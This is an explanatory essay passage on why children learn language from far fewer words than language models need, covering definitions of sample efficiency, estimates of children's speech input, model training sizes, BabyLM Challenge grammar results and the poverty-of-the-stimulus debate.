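# Human and machine sample efficiency, and what the difference says about the brain's learning algorithm

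## What does it mean to learn from less data?

A child learns to talk from tens or hundreds of millions of words, while developers train large language models on tens of trillions or more. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) puts the difference at close to a millionfold. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about what causes it and what it implies about how brains learn.

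Sample efficiency, which some writers call data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a chosen level of performance (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019, *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*). *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) measures it by fixing a performance threshold and recording how much data the learner needs to reach it. Learning from less data is useful for robots and other machines that are slow, fragile or expensive to run, because every trial costs money.

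Neither definition includes what the learner knew before the count began. That prior knowledge matters a great deal when comparing a person with a machine, though hardly at all when comparing two copies of the same program, so the definition has to include it too.

### An example: two people and a safe

Suppose a safe opens with one of 1,024 codes, and each clue rules out half of the codes still possible. Ana, who knows nothing about the owner, needs ten clues, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one code. Ben knows which eight codes the owner chooses from, so he needs only three clues.

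It is tempting to say that Ben is about three times as sample efficient as Ana. But that figure depends on how well they have to do. A person who starts with N possible codes, and wants to open the safe at the first try with probability p, needs log₂(N × p) clues:

| Chance of opening the safe at the first try | Clues Ana needs | Clues Ben needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
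| 50% | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 8 | 1 | 8 |

At 12.5%, Ben needs no clues, so the ratio is infinite. Ana and Ben use the same method, crossing out codes, so the whole difference comes from Ben's list.

Other choices change the result as well:

- Starting point: perhaps Ben made his list last week, by working through seven clues about the same safe. Counted from last week, he needed ten clues, like Ana.
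- Task: if the owner switches to a code that is not on Ben's list, Ana still needs ten clues and Ben never opens the safe.
- Unit of data: if Ana gets each clue as a short note and Ben gets each of his as a one-minute film, Ben uses fewer clues but far more bytes.

Part of the apparent gap in sample efficiency between children and language models may come from the tests. Frank (2023) warns in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that researchers often test models on complex reasoning but give children simple tasks with a lot of support. Frank expects a gap to remain even with matched tests, because adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for models and have encountered far less language.

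### Priors

Ben's list is a prior, meaning whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing its data. A prior can be built in or learned earlier. Botvinick and colleagues explain that a learner with stronger initial assumptions needs less data, provided the assumptions fit the task. A learner with weak assumptions, such as a generic neural network, can master a wider range of patterns but generally needs more data.

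An old experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow shows how a prior can form. Harlow gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a food reward, and let them choose six times before he brought out a new pair. After many pairs, the monkeys guessed on the first try and then chose correctly on the other five. One observation was enough because they had learned from the earlier pairs that the same object in a pair always hid the food. Whether they learned from little data depends on whether the earlier pairs count as part of that data.

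### Basic terms

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons. A synapse is a connection between two neurons, and its strength can change with experience.

Artificial neural networks borrow the outline of this arrangement. *Superposition mechanism as a neural basis for understanding others* (2022) gives a plain account of how they work. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs (x) by weights (w), adds the results together with one more number, the bias (b), and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

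output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. They start out as random numbers, and learning consists of adjusting them. Writers often compare one parameter with one synapse, but the comparison is rough, and nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to a synapse.

A token is the unit of text a language model processes. It can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and on average it is about three quarters of an English word.

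Loss is a model's average prediction error. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did. In bits, a probability of one half gives an error of 1 and a probability of one eighth gives an error of 3. Training reduces the loss in small steps. In each step, backpropagation computes how each parameter should change, the training program changes all of them slightly, and the next step uses more data. The steps have to be small because large ones would overwrite what the network learned before. Botvinick and colleagues give small steps and weak priors as the two main reasons the first game-playing networks learned so slowly.

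Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a body of data. An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. A model that trains for ten epochs on 100 million tokens processes a billion tokens but receives only 100 million. Sample efficiency normally refers to the amount of data received, which in this example is 100 million tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the learner gets rewards and punishments instead of correct answers. It has to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that earns the most reward over the long run. Its data are its own actions and their results, so researchers measure the amount of data in steps or hours of play.

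In in-context learning, a model learns a task from its prompt, with no change to its parameters. For example, a user can explain the rules of an invented card game and then ask the model to play it. A language model therefore has at least two sample efficiencies. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but the trained model may then learn a new task from a single example in the prompt.

### The argument from the gap

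Many people take the difference in data as a sign that the brain has a better way of learning. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads SSI, said in a November 2025 interview that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). To generalize is to do well on cases that differ from the training data.

Joined to a claim about the brain's speed, this becomes an argument about how far machines could go:

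1. Brains need far less data than current AI systems to reach comparable performance.
2. The brain's components are slow compared with a computer's.
3. So the brain's advantage lies in its algorithm and not in its hardware.
4. So the same algorithm on fast hardware would far exceed human ability.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares the speeds of neurons and transistors using well-known figures. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. If the work of one spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a billion operations a second do the work of a million spikes, or 10,000 times a neuron's maximum rate. The supplement cautions that the thousand operations cover only the information a spike carries, not the work of deciding whether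 the neuron fires. It says it would be surprising if that decision took well over a thousand further sequential steps, but notes that scientists have no agreed figure.

However, slow components do not make the brain poor hardware, because its very large number of synapses work at the same time. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell accepts that the brain is a million times slower than digital computers but thinks its slow speed is probably efficient. Inferring that the brain has a better algorithm also requires assuming that nothing else about its hardware, such as the number of connections, explains why it needs so little data.

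The last step is also weak, because speed and sample efficiency are different quantities. A fast copy of the brain's algorithm would need as many examples as a person does but would get through them sooner. This is a large advantage when the examples come from books, but when they come from conversations, harvests or clinical trials, the copy would have to wait for them as a person does.

### Where the rival explanations apply

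Researchers have proposed several other explanations for the gap, and they count against different steps of the argument.

| Explanation | Claim | Step in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | Children get richer and better-suited experience than a pile of text | That brains need far less data, if sights and sounds count as data. Otherwise, that the advantage lies in the algorithm |
| Evolved priors | Evolution did part of the learning before birth | That brains need far less data, because the count starts too late |
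| Size | The brain has more synapses than models have parameters, and larger networks need less data | That the advantage lies in the algorithm, because the number of synapses is hardware |
| Replay | The brain reactivates stored experience and learns from it again | That brains need far less data, if repeats count as data |
| Learning rule | Synapses change by a better rule than backpropagation | None: this is the conclusion about the algorithm in its narrowest form |
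| Computation | The brain does more computation on each piece of data | That fast hardware would take the algorithm far beyond people, because the algorithm would use up much of the extra speed |

Frank discusses evolved knowledge, the senses and social interaction as possible explanations for the gap, and points out that they do not exclude one another. If one accounts for a factor of 10 and another, independently, for a factor of 100, together they account for a factor of 1,000. So an explanation can be important even if it falls far short of closing the gap alone.

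Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* considers most of these answers and finds none satisfactory. It also argues that neural networks appear to learn from small data roughly as well as people do in narrow comparisons on equal terms, such as tests that stop people from using their priors. If so, the puzzle is why pretraining takes so much data when the same networks can learn from little data in other settings.

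### Three meanings of "algorithm"

Even if the brain's advantage does lie in its algorithm, that word covers several things, and writers often move between them without notice.

In the narrow sense, the brain's learning algorithm is the rule that changes synapses. The machine counterpart is backpropagation, together with the small adjustments that follow. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". Gwern quotes him in an essay to support the point that the biologically plausible learning rules researchers have proposed do no better than backpropagation, and often do worse.

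Other writers use "learning algorithm" to mean the wider design. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023) lists what the designer of an artificial network specifies: the objective (what the network should achieve), the learning rule, and the architecture (how its units connect). Replay is also part of the wider design. On this view, the brain's advantage could come from its objectives, even if its learning rule is ordinary. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, propose that the brain optimizes many objectives, which vary across brain areas and change as a child develops. Patel's essay similarly suggests that evolution found good objectives and settings for learning, while the learning itself still happens within a lifetime.

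The word can also cover a brain's innate starting state, meaning the wiring and tendencies it has before it learns anything. Botvinick and colleagues treat evolution as the slowest in a series of learning processes, each of which supplies priors to a faster one. They add that, on this view, evolution selects for a learning algorithm that exploits the regularities of the environments in which brains evolved, rather than for a truly general-purpose one.

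The line between design and starting state is not sharp. A convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. This is both a design choice and a prior about images.

The differences matter most for the claim about fast hardware. If engineers discovered a better learning rule, they could try it in existing networks, on any subject. If the brain's efficiency comes from a large set of objectives, they would have to find out what these are and how they work together. A starting state would be harder to use, because engineers would have to copy the product of a very long evolutionary search or repeat part of it. The result might help most with the things that human ancestors had to learn, such as faces, tools and speech, and much less with chemistry or computer code.

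## How many words does a child hear, and how many does a language model read?

Nobody has recorded every word of a childhood. The Speechome project made one of the most ambitious attempts, putting cameras and microphones in every room of one family's apartment for three years. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Dupoux, 2016) reports that the project produced 140,000 hours of audio, of which researchers had transcribed only a little over 3,000. Published totals therefore come from recording some hours, counting the words and multiplying. The totals differ because researchers recorded different families and disagree about which words count.

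### Home visits and day-long recordings

The American researchers Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 families for an hour a month, starting when the child was seven to nine months old and stopping at the third birthday. In *The Early Catastrophe*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), they multiplied the hourly averages by 14 waking hours a day:

| Families | Words an hour | Words a year | Total by age four |
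|---|---|---|---|
| On welfare (6 families) | 616 | 3.2 million | 13 million |
| Working-class (23) | 1,251 | 6.5 million | 26 million |
| Professional (13) | 2,153 | 11.2 million | 45 million |

The difference between the top and bottom rows became famous as the "30 million word gap". The estimate is based on one hour a month with an observer in the room, and the bottom row covers six families.

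Jill Gilkerson and colleagues at LENA, which makes small recorders that children wear in a pocket, published a much larger study in 2017. They collected 49,765 hours of recordings from 329 families with children aged two months to four years, as the radio station WBGO (2018) reported. Software estimated the number of adult words spoken near the child, including speech not addressed to the child but excluding television. The average was about 13,000 words a day, which Chang and Bergen convert to 19 million words in the first four years in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021).

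The LENA team found a gap of about 4 million words between high-income and low-income groups by age four. They found a gap close to 30 million only when they compared the most talkative 2% of families with the quietest 2%. So children differ widely in how many words they hear, but income explains much less of the difference than Hart and Risley's figures suggest. A separate study of five poor and working-class communities found that the lowest-income children in South Baltimore heard 1.7 times as many words an hour as Hart and Risley's poorest group.

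*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) combines Hart and Risley's data with data from the five communities to get an average of 1,537 words an hour, or about 561,000 a month. A child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.71 times as much, so roughly two thirds of children should hear between 330,000 and 960,000 words a month.

### Speech to the child and speech around the child

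Most of these recordings come from the United States, where adults talk to babies a great deal. The Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in the Bolivian lowlands, talk to babies much less. *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019) used records from observers who noted every half hour what each person in a cluster of households was doing. In 1,546 observations of infants under one, someone was talking one-on-one to the infant only 18 times, or 0.7 minutes per daylight hour. The figure stayed below one minute until age four, while other people present received about four minutes.

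The observers measured time, not words, but Dupoux's estimates for other communities imply roughly 190 words per minute of speech. At that rate, one minute an hour over a 12-hour day gives Tsimane children about 2,300 words a day, or a little over 3 million by age four, and they still grow up speaking Tsimane.

This low figure leaves out speech to groups and speech between other people, which can make up most of what a child hears. Cristia and colleagues reproduce counts from a study of Mayan children in Mexico and children in Chicago:

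| Child | Utterances to the child | Utterances overheard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayan, 13 months | 55 | 220 | 275 |
| Chicago, 14 months | 605 | 341 | 946 |

The Chicago children heard 11 times as much speech directed to them, but only 3.4 times as much speech in total. Even within a single community, estimates depend on which sounds are counted. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, analyzed long recordings of Tsimane children. Their estimate quadrupled when they counted overlapping speech, background speech and non-linguistic sounds in addition to near and clear speech.

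It is not obvious which definition is right, but for a comparison with language models, it is more consistent to count both the speech directed to children and the speech they overhear. Developers count all the text a model trains on, including a great deal that teaches it little. Cristia and colleagues cite evidence that children learn more vocabulary from speech directed to them than from speech they overhear, so the wider count probably overstates a child's useful input.

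### Totals at different ages

The table below extends four monthly or daily rates to age 18. The low and high rates are the rough bounds in Frank's 2023 article. No column includes reading. The figures for older children assume that the early-childhood rate continues, which nobody has checked with recordings on a similar scale.

| Age | Low: 100,000 a month (3,300 a day) | LENA average: 13,000 a day | Frank's 2026 average: 561,000 a month (18,400 a day) | High: 1 million a month (33,000 a day) |
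|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 million | 9 million | 13 million | 24 million |
| 5 | 6 million | 24 million | 34 million | 60 million |
| 12 | 14 million | 57 million | 81 million | 144 million |
| 18 | 22 million | 85 million | 121 million | 216 million |

Most of the totals that appear in discussions of AI fit somewhere in this table, usually towards the right:

- 10 to 30 million words before a child speaks in sentences. Frank gave this range in an interview that Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reports. It is close to the 10 to 33 million words by age three that *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) takes from Hart and Risley. It covers speech only.
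- About 50 million by age five. This follows from a rate of 10 million words a year, which *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) gives for a child learning English. It is about twice the LENA average.
- 100 million by about age 12. This is the upper limit on training data in BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on a child-sized number of words. A child would need to hear 23,000 words a day to reach it from speech alone, so it is best read as a generous round number.
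- 200 million by adulthood. Patel's essay assumes 2,000 words an hour, which gives this total at about 15 waking hours a day. It counts words seen as well as heard, so it includes reading.
- 400 million by age 20. This is Frank's rough upper bound for a keen reader, who gets through two or three books a week and so adds about 10 million words a year.

The BabyLM figure combines speech and writing in proportions that have little basis in measurement. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, point out that only 58% of the competition's second corpus is transcribed speech, and that researchers do not agree on what share would be realistic. All of the totals leave out what a child sees, touches and otherwise senses.

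### How much text models train on

Developers report training data in tokens. OpenAI gathered about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, its 2020 model, but processed only 300 billion in training. Frank's 2023 article uses the larger figure. Google DeepMind trained its 2022 model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Later open models, whose parameters anyone can download, used far more. Meta's technical report for Llama 3.1 (2024) gives 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest version, and Alibaba's report for Qwen 3 (2025) gives 36 trillion. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, on 28.5 trillion. The amount grew 120-fold in the five years between GPT-3 and Qwen 3.

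The leading closed laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish how many tokens they train their current models on, so Patel's range for frontier models, tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, is an estimate.

### The ratios

The next table converts tokens to words, at three quarters of a word per token, to compare models with children. This rate is only approximate for models that also train on code and other languages. The total for a three-year-old comes from Frank's 2026 average.

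| Model | Words of training data | Three-year-old (20 million) | 12-year-old (100 million) | Adult (200 million) | Keen reader aged 20 (400 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.23 trillion | 11,000 | 2,300 | 1,100 | 560 |
| Chinchilla | 1.05 trillion | 53,000 | 11,000 | 5,300 | 2,600 |
| Llama 3.1 | 11.7 trillion | 590,000 | 120,000 | 59,000 | 29,000 |
| GLM-5 | 21.4 trillion | 1.1 million | 210,000 | 110,000 | 53,000 |
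| Qwen 3 | 27 trillion | 1.4 million | 270,000 | 140,000 | 68,000 |

For the three recent models, the ratios run from about 30,000 to a little over a million. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that children hear 10 to 100 million words and modern models read 1 to 10 trillion, which gives a similar range of 10,000 to a million.

Patel's "close to a million" is at the top of this range. For that ratio to hold against an adult's 200 million words, a model would have to train on well over 200 trillion tokens, several times more than any model in the table. Published training sizes better support a ratio of around 100,000 for an adult. A ratio of a million is about right for a three-year-old, but the model is also much further ahead of a three-year-old than of an adult in what it has learned.

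Uncertainty about how many words children hear has a limited effect on the ratio of a model's words to a child's. Using the LENA average instead of Frank's would raise the ratio by less than 50%. Using the low rate in the earlier table, which is about a sixth of the average, would change it by less than a factor of ten.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio compares how much data the two learners received, not how much they need to perform equally well. Developers have little reason to stop at the minimum. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 3.1 models well past the point that makes the best use of its computing budget for training, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one of the same quality. Those models received 15 trillion tokens, but a model might reach a child's command of English with far fewer.

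Models also learn many things that children do not. Qwen 3's training data cover 119 languages and dialects. In Llama 3.1's data, about 25% of the tokens were mathematics and reasoning, 17% were code and 8% were in languages other than English. Removing these would halve the data, leaving about 5.9 trillion words of general text, which is still about 29,000 times an adult's total. But the remaining text covers law, medicine, history and thousands of other subjects, and no adult knows more than a small part of it.

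One way to allow for this is to estimate how much a person has to learn in order to know a language. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) did so in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. They measured knowledge in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities, as each clue to the safe did for Ana. For an adult speaker of English who knows 40,000 words, their best guesses were:

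| Kind of knowledge | Bits |
|---|---|
| What the words mean | 12,000,000 |
| Which sounds make up each word | 400,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| The speech sounds of English | 750 |
| Syntax (how words combine into sentences) | 700 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, about the size of one phone photo. Nearly all of it is word meanings, at 300 bits each. The bounds are wide, from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, but even the upper bound is only about 5 megabytes.

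An adult who has heard and read 200 million words would have had to retain only one bit for every 16 words, on average, which makes human language learning look less remarkable than the ratio does. But a small amount of knowledge can take a lot of data to acquire. A word that occurs once in every ten million words of speech comes up about twice in a child's first 20 million, however well the child learns. The number of bits also depends on the learner's priors. Syntax could require as few as 700 bits only if the learner already considers the right kinds of sentence structure.

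The 1.5-megabyte figure also leaves out the facts, faces, places and skills a person knows, many of which people learn through language, so comparing it with the whole contents of a large model would be unfair. A closer comparison is to give a model only as many words as a child hears and test what it has learned about the language.

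## What does a language model learn from a child's amount of words?

The BabyLM Challenge has run this experiment every year since 2023. Researchers train language models on at most 100 million words in the Strict track or 10 million in the Strict-Small track, and the organizers score all the models on the same tests. The best models do nearly as well as people on common points of English grammar. They do much worse on world knowledge, conversation and some rare constructions.

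### The rules

The organizers supply a corpus for each track. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, list what the 100-million-word version contained:

| Source | Words |
|---|---|
| CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children | 29 million |
| Children's stories from Project Gutenberg | 26 million |
| Film and television subtitles | 20 million |
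| Simple English Wikipedia | 15 million |
| Conversations between adults | 9 million |

*BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) reports that material suited to children made up 39% of the corpus in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Teams can also assemble their own text if they stay within the word limit.

In BabyLM's first two years, teams could train on the same words as many times as they liked. Since 2025, a Strict model may process at most 1 billion words, counting repeats, and a Strict-Small model at most 100 million, usually over 10 epochs. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for the limit in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. Children may learn again from their memories, but it is implausible that they replay everything they hear hundreds of times. Long training also favors teams with more computers. The 2026 edition kept the limit, removed toxic sentences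 from the corpus and added a track that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese.

### How BLiMP tests grammar

The competition's main grammar test, BLiMP, is a collection of minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the individual words. The model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

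For *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote templates for 67 kinds of contrast and had a program fill each one with words to make 1,000 pairs of sentences. They asked 20 English speakers in the United States to choose between the sentences in a sample of pairs. Individuals picked the intended sentence 88.6% of the time, and the majority picked it 96.4%. The second figure is probably closer to what people know, because a majority vote removes most careless mistakes. But it may be slightly too high, because the researchers dropped two kinds of contrast on which too many people disagreed with the intended answer.

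*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* criticizes the templates for producing sentences with little variety in structure and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues give "Sam ran around some glaciers" as an example of an implausible meaning, but point out that the two sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the oddness should not favor either one.

### Results by year

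The table gives BLiMP scores in percent. The 2026 model is from *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) and was not a competition winner.

| Year | Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT, winner of both tracks | 80.5 | 85.8 |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT, winner of both tracks | 81.2 | 86.1 |
| 2025 | GPT-2 design, a simple baseline | 66 | 75 |
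| 2025 | GPT-BERT, next-word version within the new limit | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| 2025 | AMLM (Strict-Small) and Simple Diffusion (Strict), winners on language tasks | 71.4 | 77 |
| 2026 | RecursiveGPT, within the limit | 72.2 | 80.7 |

With 100 million words, GPT-BERT scored within three points of an individual person, but it still made about 14 mistakes in 100 pairs, compared with about 4 for the majority vote. Much of the learning required only a tenth of that text, since going from 10 million words to 100 million raised the score by only five points.

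These scores are high even compared with those of much larger models. Warstadt and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-2, which trained on 40 gigabytes of text (roughly 7 billion words), scored 81.5%. GPT-BERT nearly matched that with 10 million words, about 700 times fewer. The comparison is rough, because the competition filters the test items and GPT-BERT went over its text many more times. Charpentier and colleagues also found that some of the 2025 models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. So the trillions of extra words in a large model's training data improve this kind of grammar little, and the ratio of that data to a child's greatly overstates how much more text a model needs to learn it.

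Competitors have started to get results in other languages too. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition that limited training data to 102 million words of Chinese but did not limit epochs. The best of 18 teams averaged 61.0% on eight grammar and comprehension tasks. Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model trained on far more text, averaged 57.8%, and an older Chinese model, also trained on more text, averaged 66.0%.

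### How GPT-BERT works

GPT-BERT combines two ways of training on text. In the sentence "The children fed the ducks", a next-word model, such as GPT, predicts "fed" from "The children". A masked model, such as Google's BERT, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, so it would use both "The children" and "the ducks" to predict "fed".

When "fed" follows "children", a next-word model normally predicts "fed" at the position of "children", while a masked model predicts it at the position of "fed", which is hidden. Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, moved the masked predictions one position to the left. Both kinds of training then predict a word at the position before it, so one network can do both with the same parameters. They made two copies of the text, one for each method, and settled on 15 parts masked training to one part next-word training.

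Combining next-word and masked-word training worked better than either method alone. Adding 6.25% masked training to a next-word model raised its BLiMP score by 4.2 points when the test let the model use the words on both sides of the one it was predicting. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from the wider field of entries, including a second model that combined the two methods and also beat the baselines.

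Masked training probably helps because it can hide different words each time the model returns to a sentence, which creates more exercises from the same text. The larger GPT-BERT processed about 31 billion tokens in training, more than 200 times the length of its corpus. By contrast, Gülbahar and colleagues found that extra passes over the training text made ordinary next-word models worse.

This would also explain why scores fell in 2025, when the new limit ruled out such long training. The 2025 version of GPT-BERT in the table also had to judge sentences without using the words on both sides of each word, which lowers scores. But AMLM, a masked model whose training focuses on the words it predicts worst, did no better even though it can use both sides, so the limit is probably the main cause.

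A different choice of text does not explain the drop. Charpentier and Samuel trained on equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by another language model. Cosmopedia could pass on knowledge from that model's much larger training data. But when they trained the 10-million-word version on the BabyLM corpus alone, its BLiMP score was only 0.2 points lower.

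It is unclear how closely masked training resembles human learning. Bazin and colleagues object that people learn to produce sentences as well as understand them, while a purely masked model does not learn to produce them. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) points out, however, that listeners sometimes work out a missed word from the rest of the sentence.

The 2025 competition brought little further progress in the larger track, Strict. Simple Diffusion, a masked model that borrows its training method from image generators, averaged 58.4 across the language tasks, while the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. In the smaller track, Strict-Small, AMLM beat GPT-BERT by one point. Charpentier and colleagues gave separate awards to the models that most resembled people, judged by, for example, how well their predictions matched human reading times. CLASS-IT, which had extra training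 in following instructions, won the award in Strict, and MoEP, which sends different words through different parts of its network, won it in Strict-Small.

### World knowledge and conversation

The same models do poorly on basic knowledge of the world. EWoK, another test in the competition, measures this with pairs of sentences about things like where objects are and how they move. Random guessing would give a score of 50%. The original GPT-BERT scored 54.6% when trained on 10 million words and 58.4% when trained on 100 million, and the 2025 version scored 49.5% and 52.3%.

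In another test, the model gets a description of objects being moved in and out of numbered boxes and chooses one of five answers about what a box contains. The 2025 GPT-BERT got 34.6% right after training on 10 million words and 30.9% after training on 100 million, while guessing would get 20%. Gülbahar and colleagues treat this test with caution because a model should not get worse with more data.

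Models trained on 100 million words were also much worse than children at recognizing when a speaker breaks the usual rules of cooperative conversation, such as staying relevant. Charpentier and colleagues describe this result, which comes from a study by Raha Askari and colleagues.

Small models also struggle to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, so the organizers gave up their plan to test them that way. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanisms behind this in-context learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. If so, a language model needs far more text than a child hears before it can learn a new task from a few examples.

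It makes sense that grammar needs less text than knowledge. Almost every English sentence contains a verb that has to agree with its subject, so a model gets millions of examples of the same rule. A particular fact about ducks may come up only once or twice. Grammar's smaller need for text also fits Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate that syntax is a tiny part of what an English speaker has to learn. Children also learn about ducks by looking at them, which a model trained only on text cannot do.

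### Rare constructions

BLiMP mostly covers constructions that are common in any large body of text. Linguists who argue that some grammar is innate rely on rarer ones. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, built a test called PoSH-Bench from four of these:

- Question formation: "The man who did read the book will leave" becomes "Will the man who did read the book leave?" The wrong version moves "did" to the front instead of "will".
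- Binding: "The boy said the girl likes herself" is correct, and "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not.
- Islands: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is correct, and "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- *Wanna*: "When do you wanna laugh?" is correct, but "Who do you want to laugh?" cannot become "Who do you wanna laugh?"

They trained models with the GPT-2 design on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The three smaller sets were mostly transcribed speech, with sentences that directly showed the correct rule removed. As a check, they tested a much simpler program that only counts sequences of up to five words and cannot represent sentence structure. The table gives the percentage of pairs each got right.

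| Construction | Model, 10 million words | Model, 50 million | Model, 100 million | Word counts, 100 million | Original GPT-2, about 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 56 | 54 | 52 | 58 | 79 |
| Binding | 53 | 65 | 73 | 43 | 78 |
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 82 | 64 | 95 |
| *Wanna* | 78 | 85 | 92 | 74 | 44 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the models beat chance on all four constructions with only 10 million words. This means little for question formation, because the word-counting program did better than the models, and the models' scores fell as they got more text. The binding and island results are better evidence that a model can learn something about sentence structure from a child's amount of words, because the models clearly beat the word counts on those constructions and improved with more data. The original GPT-2 failed on *wanna*, probably because its training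 data was mostly written text, where the word is rare.

Children eventually do much better than the models on two of these constructions. In earlier studies that Yang and colleagues collected, children's accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at about six. On question formation, it rose from 38% in children aged three to four and a half to 80% in older children, up to almost six. By then, children have typically heard between 10 and 60 million words. The scores are not directly comparable, because the children had to say the questions or act out sentences with toys, while the models only had to rank two sentences.

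Yang and colleagues say the models' scores on binding level off at about 75%. The scores were still rising up to 100 million words, but the original GPT-2, trained on about 70 times as much text, scored only 78%. Language models can exceed this level, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test.

An earlier experiment looked more closely at how models form questions. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore and colleagues trained two networks on 9.6 million words from CHILDES. One was a transformer, the design behind current language models, and the other an LSTM, an older design. They then compared two rules:

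- Linear: move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front.
- Hierarchical: move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

For a simple sentence like "The dog will bark", both rules give "Will the dog bark?" The researchers trained the networks on sentences like this, then tested them on ones where the rules give different answers, such as the sentence about the man and the book. Bazin and colleagues report that the transformer followed the correct, hierarchical rule in 26% of cases and the LSTM in 15%. Both scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the networks had mostly learned the wrong rule.

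### Is some grammar innate?

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with some knowledge of how languages work. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yang and colleagues set it out in steps, which come to this:

1. To learn a language, children have to find the correct rules among many possible ones.
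2. What they hear is limited and sometimes misleading, and does not rule out most of the wrong rules.
3. Children reliably find the correct rules anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could do so from the same input.
5. So children must have innate biases that are specific to language.

Part of the dispute is about how poor the input is. Sentences that show the correct rule for questions make up less than 0.1% of speech to children by one count, and 0.22% of Yang and colleagues' training text. If sentences average five words, a child who hears 10 million words hears two million sentences, and 0.1% of those is 2,000 examples. However, these examples may not matter much. When Yang and colleagues put them back into the training text at their natural rate, the models did not consistently improve.

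Bazin and colleagues cite Steven Piantadosi, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), and Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), among those who hold that language models refute the argument. The case for this view is that the models learn to write grammatical English although nobody builds rules of grammar into them. But step 4 is about a learner with a child's input, and the models that write so well have trained on thousands of times more.

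Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) defend Chomsky's argument in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*. They tested Yedetore and colleagues' two networks on questions with two gaps, such as "Which article did you file without reading?", where the article is both what the person filed and what they did not read. English speakers reject "Which article did you file the report without reading?", where "the report" fills the first gap. The transformer chose the acceptable question in 31% of such pairs and the LSTM in 49%. On a related construction with "and" ("Which article did you file and read?"), they scored 69% and 21% respectively.

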